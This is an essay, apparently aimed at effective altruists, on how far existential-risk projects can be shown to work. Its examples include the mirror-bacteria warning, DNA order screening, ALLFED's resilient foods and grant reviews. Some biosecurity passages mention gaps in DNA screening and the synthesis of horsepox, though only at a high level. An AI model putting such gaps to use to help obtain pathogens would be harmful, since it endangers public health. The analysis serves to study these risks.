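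That damage could have been enormous, but nobody has shown that it would have ended humanity. People could have covered up and worked indoors, but a severe enough loss of ozone might have harmed crops and plankton enough to cause a global famine, so the existential risk wasn't zero. Humanity was also lucky that industry built its refrigerants around chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought bromine-based refrigerants might have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

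### Soviet nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new countries, guarded by soldiers whose pay was becoming unreliable. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping to secure and dismantle them, and the programme continued for two decades. It paid for secure storage and transport, for cutting up missiles and bombers, and for jobs for weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By its own count, the programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles.

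Americans could see much of this happen, because inspectors visited the sites and satellites could photograph the sliced-up bombers. But nobody can directly observe whether the programme prevented thefts. There is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a Soviet warhead, but there might not have been one without the programme either, because Russia had its own reasons to guard its weapons. Some critics in Congress also complained that American money let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons, which would have undone part of the benefit.

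People also disagree about how much credit belongs to the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. It had funded a Harvard study, led by Ashton Carter and others, of what could happen to the arsenal if the Soviet Union fell apart. Nunn had been worried since visiting Moscow after the failed coup in August 1991, and had already tried and failed to pass a broader aid plan. That November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and other experts together with Nunn and Lugar, and the Senate passed the bill within days. The timing makes this an attractive example for donors, because a small research grant seems to have led to a very large government programme. The study probably gave the senators better arguments and a better bill, but it is harder to believe that they would have done nothing without it. Carnegie's share under the methods for dividing credit would therefore depend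 heavily on a guess about what the senators would have done without the study.

A stolen warhead could have destroyed a city, which would not have been an existential catastrophe. The programme may have reduced existential risk more by leaving three fewer countries with nuclear weapons than by preventing theft, because there were then fewer ways for a large war to begin. But Russia and the United States each kept thousands of warheads, and most of the risk of a full-scale nuclear war came from a possible conflict between them.

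### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and about 30% of unvaccinated people who caught the common form died. It was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease. Health workers searched for every outbreak and vaccinated the people around each case, which stopped the virus from spreading. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

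The eradication of smallpox was unusually easy to check. The virus has no animal host, almost everyone who catches it develops a visible rash, and survivors usually have scars. Teams searched house by house, offered rewards for reporting a case, and waited at least two years after a country's last known case before certifying it free of smallpox. No natural case has appeared since.

The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox eradication campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while its military was developing the virus as a weapon. In 1971 an outbreak in the Soviet port of Aralsk infected ten people and killed three, and some experts later blamed a nearby open-air weapons test. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the military kept about 20 tonnes of the virus ready for use. Outsiders have never been able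 to confirm his figure or establish what happened to all of the material.

Eradicating smallpox made it more dangerous as a weapon, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people alive today have no immunity. The campaign saved tens of millions of lives, but it may have slightly increased existential risk, since it removed a natural disease that had never come close to ending humanity and left people more vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Vaccine stockpiles reduce some of that vulnerability, because the vaccine can work even a few days after exposure. Extinction would be very unlikely in any case. If everyone caught smallpox and 30% died, more than 5 billion people would survive, though a society that lost so many people at once might struggle to recover. Smallpox could also return. Official stocks remain in one American and one Russian laboratory, and in 2018 Canadian scientists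 published a description of how they built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

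## Has work on biological risk produced a clear success?

The strongest candidate is a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with DNA that twists to the right and proteins made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot flip every molecule at once, so people would have to build it.

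Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. James Smith runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that studies the danger from mirror bacteria. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he compared a mirror bacterium meeting an immune cell to a left hand going into a right-handed glove. He and others fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack them. The bacteria might then spread through soil and water and infect many species at once.

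### How the warning came about

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, soon after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, and the magazine *Wired* described it again in 2010. Biologists paid little attention because the technology seemed remote.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), had heard of mirror organisms by March 2015, when one of its analysts interviewed the biologist Kevin Esvelt about the ecological risks of synthetic biology. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Kevin Esvelt, March 31, 2015* (2015), Esvelt ranked four worries by severity and put mirror organisms in the last group because he thought scientists could easily contain them.

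*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room. The foundation then awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

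Meanwhile, someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 the foundation began funding Esvelt, by then at MIT, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. In February 2022 he described his growing concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that he had missed something. Relman took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of scientists tried to prove that mirror bacteria would not threaten humanity's existence.

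*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The 38 researchers could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, nobody should create mirror organisms and funders should refuse to pay for attempts. They also proposed preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

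Several of the signatories had been trying to create mirror life before they came to oppose it. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had both hoped to help make it, and Adamala had shared in the 2019 grant. She said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself. Glass said he began to feel ill as Relman and an Open Philanthropy scientist took him through the arguments in early 2024. Esvelt, who in 2015 had expected containment to be easy, also changed his mind. Smith told 80,000 Hours that everyone who had said they wanted to make mirror life was now calling for people not to.

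### What has happened since

The warning led to a great deal of official activity:

- In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held an expert meeting on mirror life.
- In February 2025 a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California produced a signed appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would be safe.
- In June 2025 scientists met in Paris, where the chair of the host institute's ethics committee said that research to create mirror life should not go ahead, as Institut Pasteur (2025) reported.
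- In September 2025 there was a further conference in Manchester, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) describes, and a workshop at the US National Academies.
- In February 2026 the World Health Organization published guidance, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits.
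- In March 2026 a panel that advises the UN Secretary-General called for a global forum to agree on "red lines", in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*.

By April 2026, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders had said they would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

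None of these steps binds anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to develop any microbe as a weapon, but it doesn't stop laboratories from building microbes for peaceful purposes. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* listed a ban on mirror life under the convention among several ideas being considered. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed a moratorium. Futurism's *No Mere Mirror* reports that Glass has called for laws against building mirror life.

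The bodies on the list are also less independent than they appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and it wrote the press release about the Paris conference. The World Health Organization relied heavily on the *Science* paper, including its estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. The paper acknowledges money and staff time from Open Philanthropy, and lists five of its authors as past or present recipients of the foundation's funding for the work. These links make the influence unusually easy to trace, but ten bodies repeating one analysis provide much less evidence than ten separate analyses. Germany's biosafety commission did examine the analysis independently in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

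### Would mirror bacteria really be so dangerous?

Some scientists doubt the warning about mirror organisms. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that they would evade the immune system isn't strong, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported his complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the drugs already available.

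Adamala and colleagues cite contrary experiments, in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both results can be right, since some mirror molecules may provoke a response while others don't. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first held a view like Perrin's, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Smith cites inherited disorders for comparison. In one that disables a major part of this early detection, about 30% of patients die before the age of two.

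Perrin's point about antibiotics is stronger for a single patient than for the planet. A hospital might cure someone with a drug that works regardless of handedness, but nobody can treat a whole forest that way. WHO thinks that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive. Andrew Ellington, a biologist who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that it would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", presumably because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues answer that the environment and the body both contain enough food without handedness for common bacteria to grow. According to the Government Office for Science's notes of the British meeting, *Mirror life* (2025),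 experts there said that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less able to cause disease, and that nobody knows which effect would be larger.

That uncertainty is hard to remove because the decisive experiment would be to build the organism. Researchers can still safely test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells react to isolated mirror molecules and which existing drugs work regardless of molecular handedness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for such work. Strong immune responses across many of these tests would count heavily against the warning.

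People can support a moratorium on mirror life while being uncertain how dangerous it would be. Hank Greely, who has worked on bioscience for about 35 years, said in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that he wasn't convinced it would end all life on Earth, because biology nearly always turns out to be more complicated than expected. He still thought the risk was large enough to justify not creating mirror life.

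Much of the remaining dispute is about what else to restrict. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that limits on early research could deprive patients of new medicines. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for scientists to bridge their differences. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Zhu wants to develop one because it might produce useful drugs more efficiently. Adamala would stop before building one because she thinks it would be fairly straightforward to get from there to a living mirror organism.

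Executives at companies that make mirror-image drugs have also objected. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes two of them, one of whom calls most of the concerns overblown. They have money at stake, but they know the field well. The same article quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who supports open discussion of the risks but thinks bans on research and funding are premature.

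### How the warning does on the six criteria

The work is largely persuasion, but it is still object-level because Relman's group got the people most likely to build a dangerous organism to stop trying. The group also spelled out a path to existential harm more fully than most projects do. An infection that can live in soil, evades most immune defences and attacks crops as well as people could plausibly kill everyone, unlike smallpox or a 1 km asteroid.

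Outsiders can also observe the change by reading the 2019 grant, the later statements by the people who held it, and the funders' refusals. BBC Science Focus reported that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism. But the abandoned work was at an early stage. Smith cites estimates that building a mirror bacterium would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the $3 million grant would have covered at most 0.6% of that. Ending the work removed a small first step, and the larger effect, if there is one, is that nobody funds the rest.

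An outsider can therefore check that scientists and funders changed course, but not that their original course would have led to a catastrophe. Laypeople have to rely on experts for that, and experts disagree. The reversals are some evidence of the danger, because scientists rarely campaign against their own research programme. Adamala and Glass gave up a project they had found exciting, which makes their judgement more credible than that of someone who had always opposed it.

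The warning about mirror bacteria probably reduced existential risk, but this is not certain. Publicity could bring the idea to the attention of somebody who wants to cause harm, and Smith says malicious actors now worry him most. But the scientists could hardly have persuaded funders in several countries without explaining their reasons. A state would also gain little from a weapon that would eventually infect its own people and crops. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. If governments overreact, patients may lose useful drugs, though that harm would not be existential.

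The most doubtful point is whether the effect will last, because it rests on voluntary promises about a technology that may take decades to arrive. Smith says most synthetic biologists who work on the problem expect it in 10 to 30 years, though some expect it much sooner. Participants at the British meeting, which two of the *Science* paper's authors attended, thought it was "at least decades" away. By then the scientists who made the promises may have retired, and construction may cost far less.

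Weak commercial pressure makes the promises easier to keep. The usual argument for building mirror bacteria is that they could manufacture mirror-image drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make many of these molecules by other means. The Government Office for Science noted that chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising ones in bulk, so a company might one day have a reason to build the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, another of the authors, wants the limit on research set well short of a finished organism, because anyone who slightly exceeded a later limit would put the world at risk.

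This project comes closer to meeting the criteria than any other with clear longtermist roots. It has a documented start, a stated path from the danger to extinction, and a visible change in behaviour by the people who mattered, but there is no proof that the danger was real.

### Would somebody else have raised the alarm?

The warnings of 1992 and 2010 can support either answer. They show that the basic idea could occur to anyone who thought about it, so someone would probably have returned to it as the technology improved. But they also show that almost nobody may follow up a published warning about the end of life on Earth for decades. The 2019 workshop went ahead with enthusiasm 27 years after the first warning. Glass says chemists and synthetic biologists did not know how far each other's work had come, and nobody had seriously examined the immunology. Open Philanthropy paid for someone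 to spend years bringing these subjects together, which no ordinary science funder seems to have been doing.

A later warning might still have come in time. If mirror bacteria were at least ten years away in 2024, a warning in 2029 would have left at least five years to act. But it would have met more resistance, because more laboratories would have had grants, careers and perhaps companies that depended on the work. In 2024, the handful of researchers involved could change course without giving up much.

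Some invented figures show how much depends on these judgements. Suppose there was a 10% chance that somebody would eventually build and release a mirror bacterium, a 20% chance that a release would end humanity, and an 80% chance that others would have raised the alarm just as effectively. If a successful alarm halves the chance of release, the expected reduction is 100 basis points, and the 2024 group can take credit for 20 of them. A sceptic might put the chance that a release would end humanity at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of an equally good alarm from others at 95%. The group's share then falls to 0.025 basis points, 800 times smaller. Nobody has evidence that would settle which set of figures is closer to the truth.

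Dividing the credit within the group, by Shapley values or any other method, would require more guesswork. Open Philanthropy, Esvelt and Relman may each have been essential, or Relman might have reached the same view without the other two once the technology improved.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The other main biosecurity projects address nearer, better-understood threats, so their performance is easier to measure. One aims to stop people from buying the genetic material of dangerous germs. Laboratories routinely order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known threats and checks whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

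In the 2015 interview, Esvelt complained that DNA companies in China and elsewhere did not screen for dangerous viruses. Many of the largest companies already screened voluntarily, through a consortium formed in 2009. Esvelt has since worked on screening, and discussed his proposals for checking all synthetic DNA in another interview with 80,000 Hours. In 2024 the US government announced that federally funded scientists would have to buy from companies that screen, and Britain issued voluntary guidance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That December the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

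Researchers have tested how well screening works, with mixed results. In one test, Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the material. In another, published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software often missed the new versions. The software's makers then improved it, and it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

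The Microsoft test is a good example of a legible improvement, because other researchers can repeat it and see whether the software still catches the disguised sequences. But an attacker needs only one supplier with weak screening. If nine companies in ten screened perfectly, an attacker who knew which one didn't would be no worse off. The best evidence that screening lowers existential risk would be a test in which skilled buyers tried every supplier and failed to obtain dangerous sequences, and the 1918 test had almost the opposite result.

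### Spotting new pathogens early

Most medical tests detect one known germ. Sequencing-based detection reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or swabs from travellers, and flags anything unfamiliar or growing unusually fast. In principle, it could find an engineered virus that spreads for months without making anyone ill. In an epidemic where infections double every three days, a warning nine days earlier arrives when only an eighth as many people are infected.

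The best-known practical results come from an American programme that tests volunteers arriving at airports. In the winter of 2021–22 it found two new forms of the Omicron variant of COVID-19, one 7 days and the other 43 days before anyone else in the United States reported them. This is a checkable success, but finding an unknown pathogen is harder. The programme knew which virus it was looking for, so it could test samples for COVID-19 and then sequence the positive ones. Doctors in Wuhan found COVID-19 itself because patients came to hospital with pneumonia, and laboratories then sequenced their samples.

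The main difficulty with monitoring sewage is detecting a virus while few people are infected. A virus that has infected one person in a thousand makes up a minute share of the genetic material in a city's sewage, so a laboratory may have to read an enormous amount of DNA and RNA to find it. Researchers at MIT and the non-profit SecureBio have been measuring how much, by comparing traces of known viruses in sewage with official case counts. A funder can use these measurements to estimate how early a system of a given size would raise the alarm, but not whether a government would act on it.

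Current detection methods would also miss mirror bacteria. The Government Office for Science noted that existing surveillance recognises only molecules of natural handedness. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

### Masks, clean air and the four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grant-making at Coefficient Giving, published a plan in 2025 with four "pillars": protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, early detection, and medical treatments that scientists can develop quickly. The first two appeal to him because they work against almost any germ. A filter that stops particles of a certain size will stop them whether they carry flu, an engineered virus or a mirror bacterium, so defenders don't need to guess which one an attacker will choose.

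Filters are also the easiest of these defences to test. American regulators certify a standard N95 mask only if its material stops at least 95% of test particles, while the best filters on reusable respirators stop 99.97%. In practice, fit matters more than the material because air leaks around the edges.

Germicidal light is harder to judge, because it has not yet worked as well in ordinary buildings as in the laboratory. Some lamps emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 British researchers and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and these lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98%. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, used an older type of germicidal lamp. Areas with the lamps had about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance,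 though the reduction was about 12% in a second analysis covering a longer period. Residents also caught infections in places without lamps, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in the chamber.

Neither experiment is a fair test of the plan under the conditions it is meant for. In a pandemic deadly enough to threaten civilisation, people would wear respirators all day and also avoid each other, so the combined protection might be far better than in a care home in a normal winter. It might also be worse if the respirators had not been distributed. Like the hypothetical charity's stockpile, the plan is an output until somebody buys and distributes the equipment.

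Protective equipment would help even less against mirror bacteria than against a virus. A virus that infects only humans runs out of hosts if enough people avoid infection, whereas mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water indefinitely. Masks and filtered buildings also would not protect crops in open fields.

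## What did evaluators find when they scored longtermist projects?

Many longtermist grants pay for research, videos or meetings, which are harder to score than a mask that a laboratory can test. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, who proposed using Shapley values to divide credit, tried to score 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund pools donations and spends them mostly on reducing existential risk. It had made the grants in November 2018 and April 2019, so recipients had had about two years to produce something.

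Sempere searched for each grant recipient on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a related site), and mostly didn't contact them. He counted a grant as successful if the recipient had done what the fund paid for, or something about as valuable.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
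| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but in his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received about 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants he couldn't judge, 65% did at least as well as expected.

None of these percentages measures existential risk. One of the best-rated grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which was still uncertain. Another grant paid $50,000 to keep a community centre in Moscow open. The centre survived and became financially independent, so the grant did as well as expected, but Sempere thought the case for the centre's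 impact was much the same as three years earlier.

Outsiders can't check most of the ratings. Sempere shared the grant-by-grant version with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish it, because a wrong rating could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. He later admitted to two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in the review. Some recipients he had found little about turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

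### Was the success rate too low or too high?

Sempere found the rate a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought the results were too good and that the fund should have taken more risk. Another pointed out that, among the grants with enough information, about a third did better than expected, a third as expected and a third worse. That reader took this as a sign that the fund's expectations were accurate.

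The case for taking more risk depends on a few grants doing most of the good. Suppose one fund makes ten safe grants, eight of which succeed and do 1 unit of good each. Another makes ten risky grants, and nine fail but the tenth does 50 units of good. The second fund has a success rate of only 10% but does about six times as much good. A fund that picks only projects with clear plans and predictable results might miss the rare grant that does far more good than the others.

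Sempere's categories can't show whether this happened, because they measure each grant against expectations, not against other grants. As one commenter noted, a single grant, even one that did less well than hoped, could have produced 99% of the good. Readers also had no similar review of another fund for comparison. The head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, wanted more reviews and suggested paying $2,000 for any that forum readers rated highly.

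### Why the organisations got no scores

Later in 2021 Sempere tried to evaluate whole organisations. He hoped to do something like the work of GiveWell, but with far more uncertainty. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates what it costs to save a life. He didn't produce any estimates that could be used to rank the organisations.

The evidence of impact was incomplete in a different way for each organization. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations had recruited 75 British parliamentarians and helped persuade the House of Lords to set up an inquiry into risk, on about $40,000 a year, but it acknowledged that it had not yet changed government policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, had given Congress testimony that Sempere thought careful and clear, but he couldn't tell whether it had affected any decision. He also skimmed the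 past work of researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and classed about 5 of them as doing work he valued, 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Readers of a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective".

Sempere also lacked a common unit for comparing projects. He considered counting research projects adjusted for quality, but a good paper on pandemics may be worth far more or less than an equally good one on economics. He also considered the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future. That would let him compare any two projects, but nobody knows how to measure one. He left out a group that campaigns for better voting systems, partly because its path to impact was too clear, while he thought most of the others had an "impenetrable fog" in theirs.

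### Feeding people without sunlight

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people if something blocks the sun, such as smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war. It had gone further than most by building a numerical model of its own impact. ALLFED (2023) estimated that in a severe case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, crops would produce 80–90% fewer calories. The shortage could last five years or more, and the world stores only about half a year's food. Storing enough in advance would cost tens of trillions of dollars.

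ALLFED's alternative is to prepare "resilient foods", which need little or no sunlight or can grow in the cold:

- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen;
- mushrooms, and protein extracted from leaves;
- seaweed;
- food made in converted paper factories;
- hardy crops moved to places that are still warm enough.

Companies already sell many of these foods, so the main problem is making enough of them quickly. ALLFED's researchers estimated that if people had only stored food, they would spend about $90 trillion on it and about 10% would survive. If factories could make resilient food for $2.50 a kilogram (dry weight), people would spend about $20 trillion and 97% would survive.

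Most researchers think a nuclear winter is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, so ALLFED's case for reducing existential risk depends on what famine might lead to, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, a lasting world dictatorship, or worse values built into later AI systems. One EA Forum user who considered only direct extinction put the annual chance of a nuclear detonation in war at 1.31%, the chance that food then runs short at 4.22%, and the chance that a shortage causes extinction at one in a million. The resulting risk of extinction is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. On those figures, resilient food could save a great many lives but would barely affect the risk of extinction.

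### Why one model gave 95% and another 50%

ALLFED's model compared its own work on resilient foods with AI safety research. It gave about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods, falling to about 60% after the first $100 million. The model assumes that the earliest money does the most good, so the comparison favours whichever field has received less. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2021) used a later version of the model and raised these figures to 99% and 86%. ALLFED (2022) reported that the peer-reviewed International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction had published the paper.

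When Sempere put his own inputs into the earlier model, the 95% fell to about 50%, and the 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was too low. He disagreed with ALLFED mainly about cost and effectiveness. ALLFED assumed that $30 million to $200 million of preparation would prevent 3–50% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. Sempere assumed a cost of $50 million to $50 billion, because big projects like the F-35 fighter tend to go over budget, and a benefit of 0–5%. He raised the benefit to 0–15% after ALLFED co-founder David Denkenberger showed that he had misread the figure as a share of humanity's whole future.

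Using rough middle values, about $80 million would prevent about 12% of the damage under ALLFED's assumptions, while about $1.6 billion would prevent about 5% under Sempere's revised ones. ALLFED's version is therefore about 50 times as cost-effective, and the difference in cost accounts for a factor of 20.

Denkenberger replied that his budget covered only planning and research, since countries would convert their factories after the catastrophe. For that cheaper programme, Sempere said he might divide the benefit by a factor of 2 to 10. On the same middle values, ALLFED's version would then be about 5 to 24 times as cost-effective. The remaining gap is mostly about whether governments would carry out the plans. Sempere expected them to ignore, forget or botch at least part of any plan. He asked whether someone with $100 million in 1980 could have made COVID-19 even 10% less harmful. Denkenberger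 thought the comparison unfair, because governments had already spent billions on pandemics and he could find nobody preparing to feed people through several years without normal harvests.

The comparison also depends on how the model treats AI. A reviewer of the paper complained that it compared resilient foods only with AI safety, without showing that its AI estimates matched the reasons people fund that field. If the model undervalues AI safety, resilient foods could score higher and still be a poor use of money. High confidence can also come from a narrow range of inputs. The philosopher Anders Sandberg's version of the earlier model gave a similar average result to Denkenberger's, but 80% confidence instead of 60% for the 100 millionth dollar, because Sandberg's inputs varied less.

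Sempere still concluded that the case for having some organisation in this area was fairly solid. He was less sure about ALLFED itself, because some colleagues doubted the quality of its work, and he wanted independent experts to assess it. He also asked for its budget and staff numbers but got no answer, apparently because he had confused its web address with a similar one.

### Has the work already reduced the risk?

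In the 2023 forum discussion, the person who suggested ALLFED's work wrote that a survey and a poll indicated that it had reduced existential risk. For the survey, Denkenberger wrote to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes. Seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. On average, they estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 17% of humanity's long-term potential, that ALLFED's work had already prevented 4% of that loss, and that another $100 million would prevent 17% of it. The poll asked people at an effective altruism conference about related work on surviving a long loss of electricity and industry.

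These answers imply a large achievement. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 10% over 30 years, a figure Denkenberger has used as an example, preventing 4% of a 17% loss reduces the expected loss by about 7 basis points. That is twice the reduction from the asteroid searches, and most of that reduction was not in existential risk.

The survey is much too weak to support such a claim. The 24 people who didn't reply may have thought less of the work than those who did. With only seven answers, one enthusiast can also raise the average a lot. If six people say 1% and the seventh says 22%, the average is 4%. Denkenberger later said the averages were a little high. A larger, more representative survey would still only show what specialists believe, because nobody had tested whether the work would change what governments do in a famine.

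Aaron Gertler asked Denkenberger how ALLFED could have achieved this when its work seemed to consist mostly of papers and workshops. He answered that after a catastrophe, officials might search the web and find ALLFED's research, journalists it had already contacted might run hopeful stories, or its contacts in the American, British and Indian governments might pass the message up. Leaders who knew that everyone could be fed might cooperate instead of fighting over food. Some governments might already have made plans without telling ALLFED. An outsider can't check any of these possibilities.

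By 2023, ALLFED had written reports for the United States, Australia and Argentina on what a national plan for blocked sunlight should contain. These reports are outputs, and adoption would mean that a ministry had its own plan, with named factories and someone responsible for converting them. Denkenberger has more recently described cheaper pilot projects, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions, which could at least show which crops fail.

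Other evaluators have reached less favourable but still respectable figures. Marie Buhl, a researcher who spent 15 to 20 hours on the question, estimated that a pilot programme to speed up food production would cost about $260 million for each basis point of existential risk it removed, with a 70% confidence interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. About five years after Sempere's review, a website that ranks philanthropists used AI models to adjust Buhl's figure and assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organisation would do a third as much good per dollar as her pilot. Denkenberger objected that it should do more, because ALLFED has received so little money that its best projects are still unfunded.

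### Ten ways to judge a project

In a piece commissioned by the charity adviser SoGive, Sempere later compared ten ways to decide whether a project to reduce existential risk is worth its cost.

| Method | Would he use it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No | Nobody can rerun the world |
| Shapley values | No | They would need even more versions of the world |
| Natural experiments | No | Suitable cases are rare |
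| Estimating the risk removed | Maybe | Speculative, but allows comparison |
| Asking people to compare projects | Maybe | Slow and hard to explain |
| Estimating intermediate results | Yes | Easier to observe |
| Thresholds | Yes | They may settle a decision without an exact figure |
| Copying other funders | Not really | Their constraints and beliefs may differ |
| Expert intuition | In moderation | It depends on the expert |
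| Scoring with a checklist | No | Twice the score needn't mean twice the value |

A natural experiment might compare people who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. It would show how the fellowship affected their careers, but not the resulting effect on existential risk. Counting intermediate results, such as papers and laws, has the same limitation, so a funder comparing a group that publishes papers with one that gets laws passed still has to judge the relative value of each.

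Thresholds avoid some of this. Sempere's lower threshold is all the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the total existential risk. If donors had $10 billion and the risk were 20%, or 2,000 basis points, they could afford $5 million per basis point. His own inputs gave $5.4 million. A project that removes risk for less than the threshold deserves enthusiastic funding, because at that price donors could remove all the risk with the money they have.

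The upper threshold is based on humanity's greatest plausible effort. Using middle values, about 32 million people work for 16 years at $63,000 a year each and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. This costs about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion per basis point. Sempere thought no donor should pay more, since a project that expensive couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world joined in.

He also warned against confusing what something is worth with what one should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Likewise, a donor may value a basis point at billions of dollars, but paying that much would waste money if someone else offers one for $30 million.

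Buhl's interval starts below Sempere's lower threshold and ends just short of his upper one, so by his thresholds the project could be anything from an outstanding bargain to barely worth considering. Sempere published the piece years after writing it, and said then that he had lost the "youthful innocence" to think such effort worthwhile, given how funders behave.

### Twelve imaginary projects

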